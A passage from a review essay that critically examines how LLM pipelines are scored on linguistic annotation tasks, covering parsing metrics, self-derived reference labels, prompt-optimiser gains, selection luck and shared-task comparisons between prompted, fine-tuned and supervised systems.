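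Numbering may also explain part of the difference between DECAP's backbone models. On English contractions, the smaller Llama model scored 28.6 for parts of speech, above its benchmark average, but only 4.6 for heads, well below that average. It seems to have recognised the words but lost track of how they were renumbered. GPT-4.1 scored 48.2 for heads on the same sentences. Tyagi and colleagues found that parsers did badly on contractions and fillers, which their human annotators found easy, and suggested that parsers are trained on too little conversation. For contractions, numbering errors are a competing explanation.

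### A metric made for the benchmark

Tyagi and colleagues had a good reason to design a new metric, since conversation is full of fragments that allow more than one sensible parse. Flex-UD scores five components from 1 to 100, and combines them as follows:

$$\text{Flex-UD} = \text{round}\left[(1 - P)\,(0.10\,s_{\text{split}} + 0.05\,s_{\text{ID}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{UPOS}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{head}} + 0.45\,s_{\text{deprel}})\right]$$

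The components are word splitting, numbering, parts of speech, heads and relations. $P$ is a penalty between 0 and 1 that grows as errors become more severe. A near miss, such as confusing two similar relations, typically adds 0.01 to 0.05 to $P$. An error that the team considers catastrophic adds 0.25 to 0.6.

Omitting a joined unit that the reference contains, such as "pitta_bread", is one of the catastrophic errors. Suppose a parser's component scores are 100, 100, 90, 60 and 70, with a weighted sum of 75. If the parser omits one joined unit and the penalty is 0.4, its score falls to 45. Flex-UD is lenient about many conventions but very strict about this one. DECAP's prompts explain the convention, which ordinary UD parsers have never been trained on.

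On Flex-UD, DECAP with GPT-4.1 scored 72.8 and Trankit 11.4, which widens the lead to 61 points. Flex-UD rewards the same rules that the prompts teach, so it does not independently confirm the lead on LAS. The two metrics can also rank the backbones differently. On the 20 sentences in the category "Others", the larger Llama model beat GPT-4.1 on LAS, 32.8 to 20.1, but GPT-4.1 scored higher on Flex-UD, 72.3 to 58.3.

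### A reference made from the system's own output

Kellert and colleagues' BiLingua Parser gives GPT-4.1 a single prompt with definitions of the relations, rules for spoken language and worked examples. They ran it on sentences from the Miami Corpus that mix Spanish and English, and on a second collection mixing Spanish with Guaraní, a language of Paraguay. They calculated LAS against two sets of reference labels.

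| Reference labels | BiLingua, Spanish-English | BiLingua, Spanish-Guaraní | Trained baseline, Spanish-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parses that experts made from scratch | 76.32% | 59.90% | 14.71% |
| BiLingua's own output after human correction | 95.29% | 77.42% | not scored |

The second row is circular because its reference labels began as BiLingua's answers, so every word that the reviewers left unchanged counts as correct. The reviewers were also told to accept any plausible analysis, and the scoring treated some related labels as equivalent, such as *obl* (a phrase that modifies a verb) and *nmod* (a phrase that modifies a noun). A reviewer who starts from a finished parse may also accept a doubtful choice that they would not have made themselves.

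This procedure would raise any parser's score, but only BiLingua went through it. The paper's abstract still says BiLingua, at 95.29%, significantly outperforms earlier baselines. The fair comparison is 76.32% against 14.71%, on a small random sample of sentences.

The 95.29% is still useful as a measure of labour. Reviewers rejected about one word in twenty, so a team that wants a new treebank can probably save a lot of time by correcting GPT-4.1's output. The figure also suggests that some of the "errors" in the first row are acceptable alternatives, but it is unclear how many, because the 19-point gap also reflects the grouped labels and any leniency by the reviewers. To separate these effects, judges would have to compare parses without knowing which came from the machine, as they did for THIVLVC, an LLM pipeline for parsing Latin.

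The baseline is weak. Kellert and colleagues trained it on an English treebank and a Spanish treebank, with no sentences that mix the two languages. Supervised parsers that other researchers had adapted to mixed language reached an LAS of 71 to 73% on Hindi-English and Turkish-German. The languages and texts are different, but those scores suggest that a well-prepared supervised parser could come much closer to 76% than this baseline did.

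The two papers also show how quickly conventions can change. BiLingua's prompt gives both copies of a repeated word the same head and label, while SpokeBench marks the abandoned copy as a false start. BiLingua splits "didn't" into "did" and "n't" and gives both the same number, while SpokeBench numbers the two halves of a contraction separately. A parse that follows BiLingua's rules perfectly would lose points under SpokeBench's, although much the same team wrote both sets of rules for the same conversations.

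### What the steps around the model contribute

No one tested GPT-4.1 on SpokeBench with just one prompt, so BiLingua is the closest substitute. With one prompt, GPT-4.1 reached 76% on randomly chosen sentences from the corpus, while DECAP's four prompts reached 35% on sentences that the team had picked for their difficulty, under different rules. These scores can't show whether the four stages helped or hurt, but they do show that the backbone model can handle much of the task with a single prompt.

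Extra steps can certainly hurt. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy a pipeline loses because its later stages can't see the original problem. They gave mathematics problems to 21 open-weight models, with up to 24 billion parameters, under three conditions:

- In the strict condition, each stage of a pipeline sees only what the previous stage wrote.
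- In the full condition, each stage also sees the original problem. The model, the stages and their prompts stay the same.
- In the single-call condition, the model solves the problem in one go.

The "tax" is the accuracy in the full condition minus the accuracy in the strict condition. It was largest for Google's Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The model solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict condition, 55.5% in the full condition and 79.5% in a single call without a pipeline. The newer Gemma 4 12B solved 86.5% in a single call, but its accuracy was still 37 points lower in the strict condition than in the full condition.

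The losses come from missing information. In the pipeline with the largest losses, the first stage lists the quantities in the problem and the question. From "Ann has 5 apples and Tom has 3 more than Ann", such a list might keep 5 and 3 but omit that 3 is the difference between Tom's count and Ann's. When Bu and colleagues told one stage of a shorter pipeline to keep the relationships between the quantities too, Gemma 3's loss fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. A placebo, in which later stages received a copy of the problem with almost every word blanked out, recovered none of the loss, so the improvement didn't come from the longer input.

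The experiment tested fairly small models on mathematics, and DECAP would lose less information between steps because its later stages still receive the words of the sentence. But its third stage has to accept the first stage's markings, so an early mistake can persist. The number of steps in a pipeline is therefore not evidence that they help. If a pipeline wins even though its steps lose information, its score understates the backbone model's ability, which slightly strengthens the case for a general gain.

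Porada and a collaborator separated a method's contribution from its language model's more cleanly by rerunning five coreference systems. They first checked that they could reproduce the published scores. Then they put the same language model, DeBERTa-large, in the four systems that use an encoder (a network that turns each word of a text into numbers for a task-specific part to compare), and searched the same range of training settings for each.

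| System | Published F1, OntoNotes | Same model, OntoNotes | Same model, other genres | Same model, pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2F (2018) | 76.9 | 81.2 | 66.9 | 78.1 |
| S2E (2021) | 80.3 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 79.9 |
| WLC (2021) | 81.0 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| LingMess (2023) | 81.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 79.4 |

The published scores are for the test set and the others are for separate evaluation texts, so only the differences within a column are comparable. The published scores of C2F and LingMess differ by 4.5 points. With the same language model, they differ by 0.5 points, and the oldest system scores highest on genres outside the training data. The design of the system still matters to some extent, since LingMess led C2F by 2.2 points on OntoNotes when both used a smaller version of DeBERTa and each was in its original configuration.

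The fifth system, Link-Append, writes its answers as text, as an LLM does. With a language model of about 580 million parameters, it scored only 66.2 on OntoNotes, against 81.7 for LingMess at a similar size. It also took 52 seconds per document, while LingMess took less than a tenth of a second. But with 13 billion parameters, Link-Append has the highest published score of the five, 83.3. Comparing designs at equal size is fair, but it hides an advantage that appears only in large models. None of the five systems works by prompting, so the experiment can't show how much a prompt pipeline adds.

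*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect faulty citations, similarly tests whether a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, trailed the leading models only because of its prompt. After a program optimised the prompt on one set of citations, Haiku did better on 831 others but still trailed the leading models, even though they used the default prompt. In this case at least, some of the leading models' advantage came from the backbone rather than the prompt.

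### What a prompt optimiser learns

Programs that rewrite prompts to raise a score leave a record of which changes helped. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do the rewriting. The agent runs a pipeline, looks for the step where mistakes begin and proposes a change to the prompts. If prompt changes aren't enough, it proposes changes to the pipeline's structure. A second agent checks that each change doesn't leak test data or tamper with the scorer. FAPO scored higher than GEPA, an established optimiser that edits only prompts, in 15 of 18 combinations of benchmark and model. The average margin was 14.1 points.

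Many of the points that a winning pipeline gains have little to do with understanding. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the reference answer. With GPT-4.1-mini, the original pipeline scored 39.2% on the validation set. A rule that answers should be brief raised the score to 65.7%, and a further rule that the model must always answer raised it to 70.3%. The model had often found the answer, or come close, but used too many words to state it.

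On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions about its response, FAPO added ordinary code that edits the model's finished response to fit the instructions. The GPT-4.1-mini pipeline's score rose from 25.7% to 93.7%, compared with 54.8% with GEPA. Much of FAPO's gain comes from this code.

Other changes make the system more useful outside the benchmark. In HoVer, the task is to decide whether several Wikipedia articles together support a claim. When FAPO extended the search for articles from three rounds to four or five, the score with GPT-4.1-mini rose from 43.9% to 84.4%. A system that finds more of the evidence is better at checking facts, though its backbone model is no better at interpreting each article.

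The closest parallel to linguistic annotation is CTIBench-RCM, in which a model reads the description of a software vulnerability and assigns it one of 263 types of weakness. The labels follow the labelling practices of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). GPT-5 improved from 72.1% to 76.1% on the test set after FAPO added rules about how the NVD handles commonly confused types. A smaller model specialised in security gained two points from a prompt that contained the phrase "standard NVD abstraction level". Most of the remaining errors involve ambiguous labels, as when a buffer overflow fits both a general type and a more specific one. The added rules helped the models predict which label the NVD would choose, but there is no sign that they made the descriptions easier to understand.

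A large fall in a score, like a large rise, can come from the format of the answer. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimisers on HotpotQA with a prompt that also required valid citations, which the score ignored. Exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, while citation validity fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points. The new prompts made the model reason before it answered, and the experiment cut off every response after 200 tokens (short pieces of text), so 14% to 47% of responses ended before any answer appeared. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, exact match rose further and the harm to content dropped below one point.

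### The best of many prompts

Teams rarely write one prompt and stop. Kellert and colleagues refined theirs through repeated testing, and FAPO tried 31 versions of the GPT-5 prompt for CTIBench-RCM. How much luck inflates the best score depends on the number of prompts and the number of test items. Suppose $k$ prompts are equally good, each gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, and their errors are independent. The expected score of the best is about

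$$p + m_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $m_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 prompts, $m_k$ is about 1.87. If each prompt gets half of 160 items right, the square root is 0.0395, or about 4 percentage points. The best of the 20 will therefore look about 7 points better than it is.

| Prompts tried | 24 items | 160 items | 1,600 items |
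|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 points | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 19 points | 7 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 26 points | 10 points | 3.1 points |

The scores of real prompts are correlated because most prompts do badly on the same hard sentences, so selecting the best prompt benefits less from luck. If the correlation is 0.75, the 7 points shrink to under 4.

SpokeBench has 160 sentences, but LAS is calculated over words. At about 11 words per sentence, the average for mixed sentences in the corpus, the benchmark has some 1,700 words. If errors on different words were independent, picking the best of 20 prompts with an LAS near 35 would add about 2 points by luck. If errors came in whole sentences, it would add about 7. The real figure is somewhere in between, which is far too small to explain DECAP's lead over Trankit but large enough to make a gain of a few points from rewording a prompt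 meaningless. The test sentences also influenced DECAP indirectly, because the team had studied them, among others, to list the speech features that its first stage looks for.

In recent experiments, gains from prompt optimisers shrank on new items but usually didn't vanish. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that, across 17 optimised prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the items used for tuning and 5.2 points on new ones, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. The gain fell only from 2.9 to 2.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but from 15.0 to 8.9 points on the other benchmarks. Three of the 12 prompts that had improved during tuning did worse on the new items, each by a single example.

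Small development sets cause the most trouble. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether a source supports a claim each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their scores differed by more than 8 points on 120 new items. Twenty-four items were too few to detect that difference, because the standard error of a single score was almost 10 points. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also tuned on only 24 tasks, then tested on 500 tasks about entirely different topics. The average score on the 500 tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a clear improvement but smaller than the gain on the 24 tasks. The paper attributes the difference between the two gains to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge.

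On CTIBench-RCM, FAPO raised GPT-5's score by 7.0 points on the 173 development cases and 4.0 on the 827 test cases. One of the two security models showed the reverse, gaining 4.1 points in development and 7.1 on the test. Averaged over the three models, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.6 points in development and 4.4 on the test. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) likewise found that different prompts agreed with one another about as well on samples of up to 5,000 hospital discharge notes as on the 150 other notes used to refine the prompts. However, prompts can agree on a wrong answer, so this result doesn't show that accuracy was also similar.

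Testing on new items therefore deals with most of the selection problem, provided that the team chooses its prompt beforehand, but it does much less about gains from learning a dataset's labelling conventions. *TextReg* (2026) uses the term "prompt distributional overfitting" for prompts whose scores improve on their training data while the gap between those scores and scores on other kinds of data widens. Such prompts often grow long and accumulate narrow instructions. They may keep working on new items from the same source but get worse on harder or slightly different tasks. A prompt that explains the NVD's labelling conventions will help with any vulnerability the NVD has labelled, whether or not the optimiser has seen it, so a held-out test set from the same database will also show the gain. Measuring how much of the gain comes from knowing those conventions would require labelling the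 same vulnerabilities by different rules.

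## Shared tasks and side-by-side comparisons with supervised systems

The team that builds an LLM pipeline usually also chooses the systems to compare it with, sets them up and runs the scorer. In a shared task, other people do much of this work. Organisers release labelled training data and unlabelled test texts, each team submits its system's answers, and one program scores them all against labels the organisers have withheld. EvaLatin 2026, the contest in parsing Latin, is a shared task, and others cover how clauses relate to each other in discourse. A yearly contest in coreference resolution is especially useful for comparing LLMs with older systems, because it has had a separate track for LLMs since 2025.

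### What a shared task can rule out

A shared task makes it harder for a pipeline to win without being better at the task. Competing systems are less likely to be badly set up, because each team wants its own to win. Hidden labels make it hard to try many prompts on the test set and report the best one, although teams in the coreference contest can submit repeatedly while it is open. No team can score its system against a reference made from that system's own output, as the makers of BiLingua did.

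Entrants in a shared task learn from examples that follow the same scheme as the test, so a high rank still partly reflects knowledge of conventions. Many of the test texts come from published collections, so a backbone model may have been trained on them even if the organisers keep the labels secret. The ranking also does not separate the merits of a method from the effects of its language model, computing budget and developers' experience.

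Milan Straka, one of the contest's organisers, built the winning system, CorPipe, in both 2025 and 2026 and had won earlier editions too. Automatic scoring leaves little room for favouritism, but experience matters a great deal, and newcomers can't match Straka's years of work with the same data.

### How the contest scores coreference

Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, describe the first contest with an LLM track, which used 22 datasets in 17 languages. The next edition had 27 datasets in 19 languages, according to Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*. Both rank systems by the usual average of three F1 scores:

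$$\text{CoNLL } F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{MUC}} + F_1^{B^3} + F_1^{\text{CEAF-e}}}{3}$$

Each of the three compares the system's groups of mentions with the reference groups. In the text "Anna examined Ben. She gave him an injection, and then the doctor left," the reference groups are {Anna, She, the doctor} and {Ben, him}. A system that mistakes Ben for the doctor might return {Anna, She} and {Ben, him, the doctor}.

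- For MUC, the link-counting formula, the reference needs three links, two for Anna's group and one for Ben's. The system also makes three, and two of them are right, so its F1 is 67%.
- B³ looks at each mention in turn. Recall is the share of the mention's reference group that the system has placed with it, and precision is the share of its system group that belongs there. For "Anna", recall is 2/3 and precision is 1. Over all five mentions, both average 73%.
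- CEAF-e pairs each system group $S$ with at most one reference group $G$ and measures their overlap as $2|G \cap S|/(|G| + |S|)$. Both pairs here have an overlap of 0.8, so the F1 is 80%.

The final score is 73%. In such a short text, a single misreading costs 27 points.

The main ranking ignores anything a text mentions only once. It also uses a lenient rule called head match, under which a system gets credit for a mention if it marks the right head word. For "the tall doctor from Leeds", marking "doctor" is enough. The overall score is a plain average across datasets, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one.

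Some datasets also require systems to restore words that a speaker left out. In the Spanish sentence "El conductor del tren vio el coche en la vía e intentó frenar" ("The train driver saw the car on the track and tried to brake"), "intentó" ("tried") has no subject of its own, so the annotators insert an empty word for the driver. A system has to insert one too and link it to "El conductor del tren".

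### How the LLM entries fared

The table lists the best systems of each year and other relevant LLM entries. "Fine-tuned" means a team trained an existing LLM further on the contest's labelled data. Exact match is an alternative rule that requires every word of a mention to be right.

| Year and system | Language model | Method | Head match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 CorPipeEnsemble | five copies of umT5-xl | specialised, trained | 75.84 | 72.76 |
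| 2025 GLaRef-CRAC25 | Gemma 3 12B | fine-tuned LLM | 62.96 | 58.98 |
| 2025 NUST-FewShot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted LLM | 61.74 | 56.34 |
| 2026 CorPipeEnsemble | seven copies of umT5-xxl | specialised, trained | 77.11 | 74.07 |
| 2026 LatticeNLP | Gemma 3 27B | fine-tuned LLM | 74.32 | 41.83 |
| 2026 UWB | mainly Gemma 3 27B | fine-tuned LLM | 73.83 | 40.76 |
| 2026 CorPipeLarge | mT5-large | specialised, trained | 72.32 | 68.79 |
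| 2026 PortNLP | Qwen3 14B | fine-tuned LLM | 68.69 | 65.30 |
| 2026 Baseline | mBERT | specialised, trained | 54.54 | 52.96 |
| 2026 Landcore | Claude Haiku 4.5 | prompted LLM | 46.19 | 40.47 |

The best LLM entry trailed the best specialised system by about 13 points in 2025 and by under 3 in 2026. The language models themselves had hardly changed, so the narrower gap is weak evidence that LLMs are improving fast. Members of Lattice, a French laboratory, made the best LLM entry in both years with Google's Gemma 3, whose 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions came out together in March 2025.

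Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026) used a larger model and a new training method, which explain the rise better than any new generation of LLMs does. According to *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, they first trained one set of additional weights on all the datasets, then a separate set for each dataset so that the system could learn that dataset's guidelines.

The specialised systems also contain large language models. Each of the seven copies in the 2026 CorPipeEnsemble has about six billion parameters. *CorPipe at CRAC 2026* (Straka, 2026) reports that the ensemble led the other systems in the open track by 9.5 points, but the best LLM entry by only 2.8. CorPipeLarge, with only 580 million parameters, came within 2 points of LatticeNLP. The tracks differ mostly in how a system produces its answer. CorPipe scores possible links between words, while the LLM entries write out the text with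 the links marked.

The 2026 contest shows that a fine-tuned LLM can nearly match a specialised system when both are trained on the same labels. It provides much less evidence about LLMs that learn the task from a prompt.

### Two ways the figures can mislead

The ranking of the 2026 LLM entries depends on the matching rule. Under head match, LatticeNLP comes first and PortNLP third, but under exact match PortNLP leads by more than 23 points. The UWB entry beats the prompted Claude Haiku by almost 28 points under head match and only barely under exact match. The results change because LatticeNLP and UWB mark only the head word of a phrase, such as "doctor" in "the tall doctor from Leeds", since marking the rest doesn't raise the official score.

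This doesn't mean that PortNLP understands the texts better, because LatticeNLP makes better decisions about who is who, and a syntactic parser could probably supply many of the missing words. But two teams raised their scores by designing their output around a scoring convention, and anyone who needs complete names from a text would rank a different system first.

Faulty reference labels can distort the figures too. The baseline scored only 6.8 on the Latin coreference dataset, which was new in 2026. After the contest, Novák and colleagues found that their conversion program had dropped part of the annotation. The original Latin corpus records some coreference as links between two mentions and some as whole groups, and the program had read only the links. With both included, the baseline reached about 37 in a preliminary test.

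The repair would raise the baseline's overall score by only about 1.1 points, because that score averages 27 datasets, but it has a much larger effect on conclusions about Latin. The repaired baseline scores higher than the 32.8 that the prompted Haiku got on the faulty data, though Haiku might also do better on the repaired data. Before the repair, Haiku was 26 points ahead of the baseline, and a reader could easily have taken that lead as evidence that prompting works well for ancient languages with little training data.

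### Conventions or backbone

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only purely prompted entry in 2026, and it finished 8 points below a baseline whose design dates from 2021. Its prompt for each dataset contained annotation advice and, in most cases, three labelled passages of up to 500 words. Novák and colleagues call Haiku a frontier-level model and conclude that fine-tuning accounts for the difference in scores. But Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, is Anthropic's small model, so the entry differs from the others in its underlying model as well as in how it learned the task. The contest has not yet tested prompting with a strong model from 2026.

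The 2025 contest gives a better idea of what prompting can do. In *Few-Shot Multilingual Coreference Resolution Using Long-Context Large Language Models*, Sajid, Latif and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, up to 300,000 tokens of labelled text in the language of the test, and up to 500,000 for four datasets. Their system finished about one point behind the best fine-tuned LLM. It used a large amount of data labelled in the test's annotation scheme, though without any change to the model's weights.

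A small experiment in the same paper shows how much such data can matter. With only the four short examples built into its prompt, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.1 on development texts from GUM, an English collection of many genres. With 300,000 more tokens of examples, it scored 50.8. On LitBank, a collection of English fiction, its score rose from 45.7 to 63.1 with 100,000 added tokens, then fell to 44.2 with 300,000. Sajid and colleagues attribute some of the losses to empty responses.

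In the best cases, examples added 17 to 19 points with the same backbone model. An effect that large would close well over half of the 28-point gap between Haiku and the best fine-tuned entry of 2026. This estimate is rough, because the experiment used a different model and two English datasets, and because examples teach the output format as well as the annotation scheme.

The scores for individual datasets also suggest that conventions contribute to the gap. In 2025, the Gemini entry trailed CorPipeEnsemble by an average of 20.6 points on the ten datasets that required systems to restore and link omitted words, and by 8.7 points on the other twelve. The Haiku entry of 2026 shows a similar but weaker pattern, with average gaps of 37 and 26 points.

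A reader can understand who tried to brake without knowing that the annotators' scheme calls for an empty word after "intentó" ("tried"). Sajid and colleagues' prompt included no instructions about omitted words, so the model had to infer from the examples where to insert them. In Spanish, it resolved only 56% of the omitted words in the reference, but 91% of those it marked were right. This suggests that it could often tell who was meant but didn't know when to insert a word.

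A second prompted entry in 2025, which combined Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3, averaged 60.09. However, its score equals the baseline's to the first decimal place on 12 of the 22 datasets, so it is unclear how much of its average comes from prompting. The entry therefore adds little to the comparison.

Novák and colleagues hesitated to attribute the 13-point gap in 2025 to a failure of understanding. They pointed out that LLMs seem to handle coreference well in everyday use, that CorPipe had been tuned to this data for years, and that researchers were only beginning to learn how to present annotated text to an LLM. Everyday use is weak evidence, since people rarely check every pronoun in a chatbot's answer. A better training method closed most of the gap within a year, which fits the second and third points.

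### Comparisons outside the contest

Researchers have also compared prompted and supervised systems on four other kinds of annotation. Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues (*A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank*, 2026) parsed five city dialects and standard Arabic. Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (*POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, 2026) parsed English web texts. Gajo, Sajjad and colleagues (*LLMs Underperform Graph-Based Parsers on Supervised Relation Extraction for Complex Graphs*, 2026) studied relation extraction, the task of identifying how things mentioned in a text are related, such as who works for which company. Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (*Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, 2026) tested a commercial service that marks how language learners use English grammar.

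| Task and measure | Prompted model, with its year | Prompted | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic parsing, LAS | Gemini-3.6-Flash (2026) | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| English parsing, LAS | Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 73.2 | 88.0 |
| English parsing, LAS | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 72.4 | 88.0 |
| Relation extraction from recipes, F1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 (2024) | 5.6 | 71.3 |
| Learners' grammar, F1 | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 75.2 | 83.9 |

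The supervised system leads in every row, but the comparisons are not independent, because the authors set up both sides themselves. Some of the prompted models were also old or small. The F1 scores for learners' grammar are calculated from the paper's precision and recall on its sample of everyday traffic.

To test English parsing, Afridi and colleagues gave each model three labelled sentences whose sequence of parts of speech resembled that of the sentence to parse. These examples raised Qwen's labelled attachment score (LAS) from 62.9 without examples to 73.2, while three examples chosen for similar meaning raised it to 70.5. The supervised parser, Stanza, was trained on 12,544 sentences from the same treebank.

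Some of Qwen's deficit comes from mislabeling relations. It gave 8.9% of words the right head but the wrong label, compared with 2.7% for Stanza. One label, *nmod:unmarked*, covers certain nouns that modify another noun without a preposition. The prompt allowed such subtypes but didn't mention this one, and both models got every instance wrong unless they received retrieved examples. Qwen also trailed by almost 9 points on UAS, which ignores labels. Some of those errors may reflect UD's rules about heads, but others are probably real misreadings. The team also ran gpt-oss-120b with reasoning switched off, so the experiment may understate what that model can do.

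**Relation extraction.** The only scores for prompting without fine-tuning come from Mistral-7B, an early, small model, and they are poor on all six datasets. The paper mainly compares fine-tuned LLMs with a parser that has 124 million parameters. On three datasets that average one to three relations per text, the best LLM scored 5 to 14 points higher than the parser. On two datasets of sentence parses, with about 18 and 23 relations per text, the parser scored 1 to 3 points higher. On recipes, which average 49 relations, the parser scored almost 11 points higher.

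Gajo and colleagues suggest that LLMs struggle because they have to write every relation out as text, which puts more and more formatting between the words that matter. The parser, by contrast, compares all pairs of words at once. This explanation is plausible, but none of their experiments tests it separately from other causes, and the recipe dataset has only 242 training texts.

In another experiment relevant to every fine-tuned LLM in this section, they trained and tested one model with a prompt that contained only a random code instead of instructions. The model did about as well as it did with instructions, and its average across the six datasets was the highest of any set-up. Fine-tuned models carried out the task even when instructed not to. A fine-tuned model may therefore do well without using its ability to read guidelines, which makes its score more like that of an ordinary supervised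 system.

**Learners' grammar.** Preply, which offers online language lessons, needed a system that identifies which of 34 grammar concepts a learner attempted, marks the exact words and judges whether the use was correct. Celikik and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 2026 model small enough for a single inexpensive graphics processor. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol on two sets of human-checked sentences.

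GPT-5.4 itself produced the small model's training labels. When the small model learned from these labels without review, it found only 41% of the correct annotations on the harder test set, where the concept, words and judgement all had to match. It found 81% after the company had GPT-5.4 review the labels using grammatical clues, filtered them with fixed rules and added artificial examples of rare errors. On everyday traffic, the small model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was about 4 points of F1 for naming the concept and almost 9 when the exact words and judgement also had to match.

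The company tested its own product on private data, so outsiders can't check the result. If the result is right, it is a clear case of a benchmark win without general understanding. The model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has learned one annotation scheme extremely well, but hardly anyone would claim that it understands English better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Human reviewers accepted about 95% of the explanations of learners' errors from both the small model and GPT-5.4, with no significant difference.

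### Where prompted systems do win

If supervised systems owe much of their lead to training data labelled under the same scheme as the test data, prompted systems should win where such data is scarce. The result of an early contest, TSAR-2022, fits this prediction. Systems had to replace difficult words with easier ones, and the organisers provided only a handful of labelled examples. A team from Heidelberg University won the English track by prompting GPT-3, although prompted models then lagged well behind supervised ones on most tasks with ample training data.

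In the coreference contests, the clearest win for prompting is on Ancient Hebrew. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 on passages from the Hebrew Bible, and CorPipeEnsemble scored 69.8. The dataset, at about 28,000 words, is the second smallest of the 22. Novák and colleagues couldn't explain the result, but noted that Gemini marked 2,327 repeated mentions, close to the 2,312 in the reference, while every other system marked too few.

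A shortage of training data alone doesn't explain the Hebrew result. Gemini lost by 25 points on the smallest dataset, which is Hungarian, and by 24 on a German dataset only slightly larger than the Hebrew one. It trailed by an average of 14.9 points on the eight datasets with fewer than 80,000 words, slightly more than the 13.6 on the larger ones. Gemini didn't lack Hebrew examples either, since most of the small training set would probably have fitted into its prompt.

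Gemini's training data is a more likely explanation. It almost certainly includes many copies of the Hebrew Bible, along with translations and commentaries that make clear who is speaking to whom. The language model inside CorPipe was probably trained on much less Ancient Hebrew. In 2026, fine-tuned LLMs scored 79.8 and 76.8 on the same dataset, against CorPipe's 74.5, which suggests that the advantage comes more from the underlying model than from prompting. That advantage may reflect knowledge of the language, memory of a famous text, or both. Testing the models on new sentences in Ancient Hebrew would help to distinguish knowledge from memory, but few people could write them.

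Whether a dataset requires systems to restore omitted words predicts the LLMs' successes better than size does. In 2026, fine-tuned LLMs beat CorPipeEnsemble on seven of the 27 datasets, and none of those seven is among the 11 that have this requirement. If the seven wins had been distributed at random, the chance of none falling among those 11 would be about 1 in 78. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were known and several of the seven datasets are closely related. Omitted words also don't fully explain the results, since on one Hungarian dataset the fine-tuned LLMs resolved them better than CorPipe but still lost overall.

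The Arabic experiment is the most direct test, because Abo Mokh and colleagues varied both the supervised parser's training data and the examples in the prompt. Their new treebank contains the same 1,000 travel phrases in standard Arabic and in the dialects of Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis. Its scheme attaches function words much as SUD does. The table gives average LAS across the five dialects on development sentences that neither system had seen.

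| Labelled data in the same scheme | Supervised parser | Gemini-3.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | not possible | 71.3 |
| Older treebanks, without dialects | 76.5 | not tested |
| Older treebanks, with Egyptian and Gulf Arabic | 82.0 | not tested |
| New treebank, dialects only | 87.0 | not tested |
| New treebank, ten similar sentences in each prompt | not applicable | 87.6 |
| All treebanks | 89.0 | not tested |

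Without examples in the prompt, Gemini performs worse than even a parser trained without any labelled dialect sentences. When each prompt includes ten retrieved examples, Gemini slightly outperforms a parser trained on all 3,500 dialect sentences in the new treebank's training set. The supervised parser outperforms Gemini only when it is also trained on the older treebanks.

The results for individual cities fit the hypothesis more closely. When trained only on the older treebanks, which include Egyptian and Gulf Arabic, the supervised parser beats Gemini with examples in Cairo and Doha. In Beirut, Tunis and Rabat, whose dialects those treebanks don't cover, Gemini leads by about 8, 7 and 15 points. But Gemini's examples came from the new treebank, so it had dialect data in that treebank's annotation scheme, which this version of the parser lacked. Without the examples, Gemini loses to the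 parser in all five cities.

The hypothesis therefore needs correcting. Gemini does best when it has labelled examples and its rival has few or none of the right kind. It needs far fewer examples at a time than a parser needs for training, though the ten it was given came from a pool of 4,200 sentences. Travel phrases also suit retrieval because they are short and many are similar. The team kept all versions of a phrase together in either the training or the test data, so Gemini couldn't simply copy the parse of a translation.

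The examples also reduced the differences between LLMs. Averaged over the dialects and standard Arabic, the scores of four LLMs ranged from 15.8 to 72.0 without examples and from 72.3 to 87.3 with ten. Llama-4-Scout, a 2025 model from Meta, rose from 24.6 to 72.3. Ten trees are unlikely to have taught it Arabic, so most of that gain must come from learning the annotation conventions and output format. The remaining 15-point gap between the weakest and strongest models is better evidence of a difference in language ability, because all four had access to the same examples.

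The supervised parser may also have benefited from the way the treebank was made. Annotators corrected trees from an automatic parser of the same general design, which is a milder form of the problem with BiLingua's corrected output. They changed more than a fifth of the heads or labels, so the effect is probably modest, but the supervised parser's final lead over Gemini on the test set is only 1.8 points.

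## Experiments that change the annotation scheme

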